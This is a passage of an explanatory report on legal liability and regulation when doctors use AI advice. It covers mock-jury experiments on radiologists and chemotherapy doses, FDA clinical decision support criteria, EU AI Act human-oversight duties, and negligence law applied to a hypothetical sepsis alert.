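Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published two such experiments in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

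The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. The radiologist made the same mistake in all five.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
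| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when the radiologist had worked without AI. The share was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and about 13 points higher for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the verdicts were close to those without AI, and the small differences could be chance.

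Some extra harshness is reasonable when a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI flagged. The alert gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and dismissing a warning can be more careless than missing something nobody pointed out. The AI's detection of the bleed also suggests that it was visible. But a bleed that the AI missed was probably hard to see, and participants made little or no allowance for that unless they knew how rarely the AI missed things.

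### What the error rates mean

The experiment's two error rates are the *false discovery rate*, the share of the AI's alerts that are wrong, and the *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 brain scans, flags 100 as showing a bleed and clears the other 900. If 50 of the flagged scans show no bleed, its false discovery rate is 50%. If nine of the cleared patients have a bleed, its false omission rate is 1%.

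In the brain bleed case, participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were told how often the AI was wrong. Telling them that half the AI's alerts were false cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the share when the radiologist used no AI. Telling them that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong cut the share from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the shares also fell, but by only 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people reading each version, differences of that size could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

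Bernstein thinks that many people imagine AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning it makes mistakes therefore makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. The verdicts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

It's also unclear whether participants drew the right conclusion from the numbers. In the example above, 59 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, so a patient's risk is about 6% before the AI reads the scan and 50% after an alert. A 50% chance of a brain bleed is a very good reason to check the scan again, even though a false discovery rate of 50% may sound like an excuse for ignoring the alert. A patient's lawyer would surely point this out, but the participants didn't hear from one.

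The false omission rate can also mislead because it depends on how common bleeds are. If only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that clears every scan without analyzing it will have a false omission rate of 1%, even though it catches no bleeds. Jurors would also need to know what share of the bleeds the AI catches, which in the example is 50 of 59, or 85%.

### Reading the scan before seeing the alert

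In March 2026, Bernstein and his colleagues published a follow-up study in Nature Health in which the radiologist worked differently. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, so the patient first has a CT scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

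*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that participants found against the radiologist less often when the radiologist had read the scan without the AI before reading it again with the AI's alert, even though the error and the injury were the same. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

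AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the second figure is close to the 56.3% who found against a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan first may therefore remove most of the AI penalty, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

The study didn't examine why participants were more lenient, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Participants may have thought the first reading showed independent judgment, or they may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a third version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice, both times after the alert. A stricter juror could hold the second reading against the radiologist, who had two chances to find the bleed and was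 warned before the second.

In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal protection. He also suggests that reading the scan before seeing the AI's output might guard against being misled by a mistaken AI, but judging first did not help people resist bad advice in the heart-sound experiment. Double reading could therefore help a hospital win more of its lawsuits without reducing the number of bleeds it misses.

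Double reading would at least show whether the alert changed the radiologist's mind, if the hospital stores the first opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Sokol's recommendation that doctors also record their reasons for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

A radiologist who misses a bleed has misread the scan. Doctors also use AI to choose treatments, and they may reasonably disagree about which is best. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law tends to favour standard treatment.

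Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The experiment had a *two-by-two design*, with four versions of the story. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose.

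The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

This design separates two possible complaints about the doctor. If participants cared only about standard care, they would give similar ratings to both doctors who used the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. If they cared only about whether the doctor followed the AI, they would give similar ratings to both doctors who accepted its advice.

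Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians were there because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. (The replication prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

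| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

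In all four groups, participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Each group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice.

When the AI gave nonstandard advice, neither accepting nor rejecting it was clearly safer for the doctor. In the 2020 study, mock jurors rated doctors who accepted it slightly more favorably than those who rejected it, a statistically significant difference. The replication found no reliable difference in any group. Doctors therefore gained no protection by rejecting an unusual dose and giving the normal one, contrary to what the legal scholars had expected.

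Averaging the rows gives the effect of each factor. In 2020, doctors who accepted the AI's advice scored 1.2 points higher than those who rejected it, and doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.7 points higher than those who gave the nonstandard dose. Among American adults in 2023, the differences were smaller, at 0.4 and 0.3 points. Among German adults, giving the standard dose made the larger difference, about 0.3 points compared with 0.2 for following the AI.

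Tobia and colleagues found no sign that the averages combined two opposing groups, one that always wants doctors to follow the AI and one that always wants standard care. Ratings clustered around a single peak in each version, and 77% of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

### How firm the replication is

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American result has lasted despite rapid changes in attitudes to AI. The pattern did last, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Americans may have become more tolerant of doctors who overrule AI. The narrowing could also reflect differences in the samples, since the two studies recruited through different survey companies and excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

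Their claim that people judged the two responses to nonstandard advice as equivalent means only that the judgments differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American adults. That limit is generous, since even the 0.71-point gap for standard advice falls within it. The estimated difference for American adults was much smaller, at 0.13 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.10 in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. For the German physicians, the interval extended to 0.67 in favour of accepting, so a moderate preference for following nonstandard advice remains possible.

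The physician sample had only 248 people, all from four academic hospitals, and perhaps few of them have the specialist knowledge or courtroom experience of a court-appointed expert. The physicians were also more lenient overall, rating the doctor's decisions about 0.7 points higher than American adults did. German adults were harsher than either group, so a patient in Germany may think a decision unreasonable even though a medical expert defends it.

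### Why the two sets of studies seem to disagree

Tobia and colleagues describe accepting AI advice as a way to reduce liability, but in Bernstein's experiments agreeing with the AI didn't clearly help a radiologist. Different comparison groups explain much of this conflict. Every doctor in the chemotherapy studies received AI advice, so those studies can't show whether accepting it lowers a doctor's liability or rejecting it raises it. Bernstein's experiments included a radiologist without AI, and the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI came almost entirely from higher liability for disagreeing.

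In both sets of studies, the researchers wrote cases in which the doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected advice that turned out to be correct. Patients are seldom harmed after a doctor rejects bad advice, and unharmed patients rarely sue. Real jurors therefore tend to hear about doctors whose disagreement with the AI went badly rather than those who saved a patient by overruling it.

The tasks also differ in the defence they allow. A cancer doctor who rejects an unusual dose can say that most of her colleagues would have given the same treatment she did, but a radiologist who misses a bleed has no similar defence, because missing one is never accepted practice. This may be why rejecting correct advice counted heavily against the radiologist but much less against the cancer doctor when she gave the standard dose. An earlier reading of the scan, or evidence that the AI often raises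 false alarms, may give the radiologist another defence.

The studies' outcome measures can't be converted into each other. American adults in 2023 gave the worst-rated cancer doctor an average of 4.74, above the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards calling the decision reasonable. We can't tell from this average how many would have found against the doctor if they had been asked for a yes-or-no answer, as Bernstein's participants were.

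### Blame for the hospital and for the software

A patient can also blame the hospital that bought the AI. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues examined this in two studies published in npj Digital Public Health in 2026. The University of Cambridge reports that after an adverse event, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action if AI was involved than if only a human doctor was.

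Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* distinguishes three arrangements: the AI does the main task with limited oversight, the AI produces an output that a doctor then reviews, or the doctor combines the AI's input with an independent assessment. People held the hospital less responsible, and said they were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment.

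This fits the double-reading result, where participants were also more lenient toward a doctor who had formed her own opinion. It is less encouraging for a system like AMIE, in which the doctor reviews a finished draft. But participants were judging a description of how the doctor and the AI worked together. A hospital could say its doctors work closely with the AI when in practice they approve whatever it suggests, and patients could not easily tell.

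None of these medical experiments asked people to divide a fixed amount of fault, so extra blame for the hospital need not mean less for the doctor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), by contrast, 199 American participants divided fault in two scenarios between the victim, the organisation that deployed a generative AI system, the person using it and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

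When people had to reassign the blame they had given the AI, they often shifted it to the victim and the user. In a hospital, the user would be the doctor, and Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts that blame would shift to them. It is harder to explain why the victim should be blamed for a machine's mistake. If malpractice juries behave the same way, a patient could lose compensation because some jurors had to move blame from the software to someone else.

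In the last stage, some participants learned about a legal rule under which a small change in the percentages could cause a large jump in compensation. A live calculator showed them the effect of their choices. Few changed their view of who was at fault. Those who did tended to justify it with a new argument or a new assumption about the facts, so a court might not be able to tell that the money had influenced them.

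### What a real trial would add

A trial would test the evidence in ways a vignette can't. One expert might testify that a careful radiologist would have rescanned the patient after the alert, and another that the AI raised too many false alarms for anyone to do that every time. Lawyers would argue over the error rates. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might generally defer to experts who favour AI, but they did not test this. Stremitzer calls their experiment "just one piece of the complex picture of tort liability" in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

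The vignettes also settled some questions that the parties would normally dispute. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to accept that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. A real patient with advanced cancer might have deteriorated on either dose, and the doctor's lawyer would argue this.

Jurors have to agree on a verdict, and this could make a difference in individual opinions much larger. Suppose a court draws twelve jurors at random from people like those in the brain bleed experiment. If 56.3% of such people favour the patient, as they did when the radiologist used no AI, about 56% of juries will start with at least seven jurors favouring the patient. If 72.9% do, as when the AI had found the bleed, about 92% of juries will. If the starting majority usually won, the AI penalty would be about twice as large for juries as for individuals. Discussion could also shrink the penalty,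 for example if one juror explained to the others that the software was often wrong.

Many claims settle before they reach a jury. The vignettes may still be useful in those cases, since lawyers negotiate partly by guessing what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, told Penn State that this kind of information can help a hospital decide whether to settle a case or buy an AI product. A hospital can use the results as a warning that jurors may punish a doctor for overruling a correct alert, but basing a settlement offer on the exact percentages would be reckless.

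### Fear of blame and needless tests

Doctors practise *defensive medicine* when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from blame. An AI alert could encourage this because rejecting an alert carries much more legal risk than following one. A radiologist who follows a false alert sends a healthy patient for another scan, and the patient will probably be relieved when it finds nothing. If she rejects a true alert, she may be sued, and "this will be used against you", as Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State.

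In the earlier example, the AI flagged 100 scans, 50 of them false alarms. Suppose a radiologist using her own judgment would correctly dismiss 40 of the false alarms but would also dismiss one real bleed. If fear of a lawsuit leads her to follow every alert, 40 more patients will have follow-up they don't need and one more bleed will be found.

That could be worthwhile if the follow-up is a quick second scan and the alternative is giving a dangerous drug to someone who is bleeding, but it could do more harm than good if the alert concerns a harmless spot on the lung and the follow-up ends in a biopsy. In both cases, legal risk gives the radiologist a reason to order more tests. Baird says this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone else. This is his opinion about how radiologists respond, and the mock jury experiments did not measure how many tests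 anyone ordered.

According to Tacconelli and colleagues, a doctor who wants to limit her liability for treatment decisions has a strong reason to follow an AI that recommends standard care, but has more freedom when it recommends something unusual. Doctors may never read these studies, but hospital policies and insurers' rules can put the same pressure on them.

Fear of liability should matter least when a doctor is confident that the AI is wrong. Tobia and colleagues measured how people judge a doctor after harm, but a doctor can also avoid a lawsuit by preventing the harm. If she is sure that the standard dose will injure this patient, refusing it is better for both of them. The decision is harder when she is only fairly sure. Evidence about false alarms might reassure a radiologist in that position, but she has to decide about the scan long before she knows whether a judge would let the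 jury hear that evidence.

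## United States and European rules on who must be able to review AI advice

Juries consider a doctor's use of AI advice only after a patient has been harmed, but regulators have to set rules for the software beforehand. Both the United States and the European Union rely partly on a clinician who can check the advice and reject it. American regulators consider whether the software makes that check possible, while the European rules also require the hospital to assign someone to do it.

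### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some computer programs. Developers may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling these programs. In December 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support software*, meaning programs that help clinicians make decisions about patients. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to predict whether FDA will regulate their product.

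A program must meet all four criteria to be exempt.

1. Input: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment that monitors the body.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Recommendation: it supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
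4. Independent review: it enables that professional to review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The input and medical information criteria mostly concern the data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Under the recommendation criterion, software is not exempt if it advises patients directly or if it replaces or directs a professional's judgment.

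To meet the independent review criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the program is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The program should also tell the clinician if information about the patient is missing. FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to decide. The program still does not meet the criterion, because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether its results apply to her patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

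Aneesh Deoras of FDA said at a public meeting in March 2026 that software built on a large language model may meet this criterion if it gives clinicians enough information for an independent review (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). That could be hard to establish, because a language model's explanation may not give the real basis for its advice.

These criteria do not follow Liu and Liu's scale. FDA lists sepsis alerts as devices, although an alert that can't order anything is only at A1. Yet it exempts sets of standard orders for a clinician to choose from, which come close to A2.

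### When the software gives only one recommendation

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. In the 2022 version, it had interpreted the recommendation criterion to require a list of options. The law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that developers seemed to have to offer several options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

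Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the result for developers is the same as if the software had met the criterion, except that FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

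One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The program on the surgical ward makes a similar recommendation, but it also raises the alert for sepsis. The drug recommendation might qualify for enforcement discretion, but the alert that prompts it would not.

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers must decide when a doctor needs to see only one option, and they could be wrong. Gonzalez and Newberger also worry that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly.

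### Why urgent advice is not exempt

The other important change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion, and critics objected that the statute does not mention time. FDA has now moved this restriction to the independent review criterion, where it fits better because exempt software must enable a clinician to review the basis for its advice, and a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to do so. If she can't examine the advice, she isn't deciding independently, even if she is free to reject it.

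FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias. Someone in a hurry has less time to consider other information, and may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its claim about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

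The criticism of the evidence is fair, although more recent medical experiments, such as the one with radiologists reading mammograms, have also found automation bias. The point about urgent decisions is weaker. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest can act quickly because she already knows what to do and why, but she may never have seen the reasons for a program's recommendation about this patient.

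The FDA illustrates the distinction with pairs of similar programs. It would use enforcement discretion for a program that recommends a treatment pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. It would also use enforcement discretion for a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but would regulate one that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements so that staff can step up care immediately.

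If a program fails the independent review criterion, FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective, but the failure does not ban the program. Requiring evidence is a sensible precaution if the clinician can't check the program's advice.

### Did the 2026 guidance change the rule for urgent software?

Lawyers disagree about how much the move matters. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) says that FDA no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) describes more flexibility but says there is still a higher risk that FDA will treat such software as a device. Covington thinks the agency's overall approach has not changed, and Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice.

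FDA's text mostly supports Covington's reading and that of Gonzalez and Newberger. FDA states that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the independent review criterion, and that software must meet every criterion to be exempt. Arnold & Porter also report that FDA removed its discussion of automation bias, but FDA only moved it to the independent review section.

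FDA caused some of the confusion itself. The 6 January version of its guidance still mentioned time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested this might be an oversight. FDA deleted the wording on 29 January.

The move probably closes one loophole. The new enforcement discretion policy covers software that fails only the recommendation criterion. If urgency had remained a problem only under that criterion, the developer of an urgent program with a single output might have argued that the policy covered it. Such a program now also fails the independent review criterion, so the policy doesn't apply.

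Still, FDA's position is open to interpretation. Deoras said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a program predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the independent review criterion. The outcome depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the advice. FDA has not said how much time that requires, and Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear how far ahead a program must predict to avoid regulation. A developer might therefore prefer to sell a three-day risk score, even if a one-day score would be more useful to the ward.

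### A drug reminder, a stroke alert and a deterioration score

The table applies the criteria to three programs. FDA gives examples close to the drug reminder and the stroke alert. The deterioration score's classification is inferred from two other FDA examples: an alert based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, which fails all four criteria, and a 24-hour cardiovascular risk score, which fails the independent review criterion.

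| Criterion | Drug interaction reminder | Stroke alert from a scan | 24-hour deterioration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Meets it: the program compares the patient's medicines with published drug information. | Fails: the program analyses an image. | Meets it with occasional vital signs, but fails with hourly readings. |
| Medical information | Meets it. | Fails: the program works on the scan itself. | Same as for input. |
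| Recommendation | Meets it: the doctor gets a notice to consider. | Fails: the program gives a specific diagnosis. | Probably fails, because the program gives a single score. |
| Independent review | Meets it if the doctor can see the source and has time to check it. | Fails: treatment is urgent. | Probably fails, because staff may have to act at once. |
| Result | Exempt | Device | Probably a device |

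FDA can treat two programs that deal with the same drug differently because one decision is more urgent. It lists as exempt a program that warns a doctor who prescribes digoxin, a heart medicine, that the patient's potassium is low. A program that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote counts as a device, partly because that decision is time-critical.

Stroke software can be regulated even if it leaves the scan to a radiologist. FDA considers a program that reads the radiologist's report and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The program fails the criteria on recommendations and independent review, even though it doesn't analyse an image.

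The deterioration score is harder to classify because the answer depends on what it is used for. If the score is used to call an emergency team, nobody will have time to study how the program calculated it. A hospital might instead use it at the morning round to decide which patients need more frequent checks, which would give doctors more time to review it and the developer a better argument for enforcement discretion.

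Covington points out that, even with the guidance, FDA has not explained how it will regulate AI-generated prescription renewals, such as those Doctronic is testing in Utah.

### What Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems and on the organisations that use them. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and education, or because it is part of a product that is covered by a safety law in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Annex I includes the medical device laws, so high-risk hospital software usually falls into the second category.

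Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having a doctor in charge does not make a system any less high-risk, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Complying with the European rules requires human oversight. In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the advice can help exempt software from regulation.

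Article 14 sets duties for the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
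- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight a system needs depends on its autonomy and risks. An overseer has little need to stop an alert that a doctor can ignore. But if a program sends its own orders to the pharmacy, someone must be able to stop it before it treats more patients wrongly.

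The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, which in medicine would usually be hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the hypothetical allergy case, the nurse hung the antibiotic bag but may have had no power to question the order. Naming her the overseer would not satisfy Article 26 unless the hospital also trained her to recognise a bad order and allowed her to withhold the drug.

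Neither article requires a person to approve each medical decision, but under Article 14 the overseers of medical software must be able to override its output. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which can include picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

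### When the European duties begin

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the later date covers products including medical devices. The original general starting date was 2 August 2026.

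A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. A sepsis program that first went on sale in 2027 could therefore remain outside the new rules for years.

The amended Act also allows the Commission to limit some requirements where the medical device laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. They could affect Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers even if the Commission reduced the developer's duties.

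A separate duty to train staff has become weaker. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a particular level. Article 26 is stricter and requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

Aircraft systems mostly fall outside these rules because aviation has its own safety legislation. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly in the cockpit.

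### The same sepsis alert under both sets of rules

Under FDA's guidance, the program that raised the 2:10 a.m. alert on the surgical ward is a device, so FDA can demand evidence about it before the hospital buys it. But the four criteria apply to software and do not require the hospital to have a doctor available when the alert sounds.

Once the European rules apply, the developer would have to design the program for human oversight, and the hospital would have to assign someone to oversee it. The on-call doctor seems suited to the role because she is trained and can reject the advice, but at 2:10 she is treating a cardiac arrest and may be unable to review it.

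The FDA has the better rule for urgent advice, because it doesn't count review by a doctor who has no time as a safeguard. The EU rules better cover the organisation that decides how many doctors are on duty, but Articles 14 and 26 have no special rule for time-critical decisions. A combination would suit this ward, with the regulator testing the alert in advance and the hospital having to show who could respond at night. Neither the FDA's exemption criteria nor the two EU articles specify who compensates the patient if the arrangement fails.

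### Neither set of rules guarantees an effective review

A clinician can also run out of time when no single decision is urgent. Suppose a doctor receives 40 recommendations during a ten-hour shift and needs three minutes to review the basis for each. The reviews would take two hours. Even if each recommendation met FDA's independent review criterion and she had the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, she would probably approve many of them unread.

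In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training", but its criteria do not require anyone to check this in a particular hospital. In Europe, a regulator could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough staff. But the article, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for a review.

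More time would not be enough. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had much of the control that Article 14 requires, and most still did not notice that the AI had broken down.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may not help much either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A developer can put a warning in the manual and an inspector can confirm that it is there, but neither can tell whether a tired doctor remembers it.

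FDA partly addresses this concern by asking developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the clinician, which should make reviews quicker. It also notes that some developers may need usability testing to establish that their software meets the independent review criterion. When the moderator at the March meeting asked what evidence would be suitable, Deoras said FDA had no specific recommendations but might request information about testing if it doubted that a program met the criterion. A developer could test whether clinicians catch planted errors, though a quiet test room would not reproduce the workload of a busy ward.

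The EU has not yet given a detailed answer. The European Commission promises further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). It could use these to ask hospitals to record how long clinicians spend on each recommendation and how often they catch errors in training cases. Without such figures, an inspector could confirm that a hospital had named an overseer but would know little about whether that person could do the job.

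## Malpractice law and proposals to share liability among doctors, hospitals and developers

Regulators can demand evidence about a sepsis program before a hospital buys it, but a harmed patient usually has to sue to get compensation. Most claims against doctors are for *negligence*. The patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. The woman on the surgical ward could have such a claim if her doctor followed wrong advice or overrode correct advice.

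### One patient, two negligence claims

In the first version, the doctor opens the alert at 3:25, the program recommends penicillin, and she orders it. Another hospital recorded the patient's penicillin allergy years ago, but the program doesn't read that hospital's records. The patient has a severe reaction and spends nine days in intensive care.

Duty is easy to prove, because doctors owe one to every patient they treat. Breach depends on the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. If the patient was awake and the doctor never asked about allergies, the doctor will probably lose, since careful doctors ask that question whatever the software recommends. If the patient was too confused to answer and her chart listed no allergies, the doctor may have done nothing wrong. Causation is straightforward, because the penicillin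 caused the reaction and a doctor who knew of the allergy would have picked another drug. The injury is the reaction and the nine days in intensive care. If the nurse had noticed an allergy bracelet and withheld the penicillin, there would be no injury and so no claim, however careless the doctor had been.

In the second version, the patient has no allergy and the program is right about the sepsis. The doctor attributes the racing pulse to pain from the operation and dismisses the alert. By morning the patient is in septic shock, and two days later she dies.

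The legal test is what a careful doctor would have done with the information available at 3:25, even though everyone in court now knows that the program was right. A doctor who was wrong still has a good defence if she examined the patient, ordered a lactate test and came back an hour later, but not if she dismissed the alert without leaving her desk.

Causation is much harder to prove in this case. The family must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient. In the New York sepsis data, finishing treatment at six hours instead of within the first hour was associated with about three more deaths per 100 patients. Suppose the patient had a 20% risk of dying with prompt treatment and the delay raised it to 23%. If 100 patients like her wait, 23 die, and 20 of those would have died anyway. The chance that the delay killed a patient who died is therefore 3 in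 23, or 13%, which is below the 50% the family must exceed.

To reach 50% on statistics alone, the delay would have to double the risk. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes an English case about oral contraceptives in which the court considered such a test, and notes that judges are reluctant to accept probabilities in place of direct proof. The family would need an expert to testify about this patient, for example that her organs were still working normally at 3:25 and that early antibiotics would probably have been enough.

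The need to prove causation gives some protection to a doctor who wrongly rejects an alert, but very little to one who orders a drug that causes an allergic reaction. Mock jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected correct advice, but participants in the replication of the chemotherapy studies were told to assume that the doctor's decision caused the harm.

The same arithmetic applies when a hospital decides whether its software should only warn the doctor or act on its own. A hospital that keeps 100 such patients waiting causes three extra deaths, yet none of the 23 bereaved families can win a lawsuit based on the statistics. If the hospital let the software order antibiotics and one patient had a fatal allergic reaction, her family could easily prove what killed her. Fear of liability therefore gives a hospital a reason to wait for the doctor even if acting at once would save more patients.

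### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate machine

Some AI systems now diagnose certain conditions more accurately than the average doctor. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, asks whether a doctor who rejects such a system's advice breaches the duty of care.

English courts judge doctors by two linked tests. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of doctors accepted that practice at the time. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the doctors' opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor therefore can't defend ignoring a useful tool solely on the grounds that colleagues ignore it. Courts have used the *Bolitho* test to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

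Berz's argument against a general duty to defer runs as follows.

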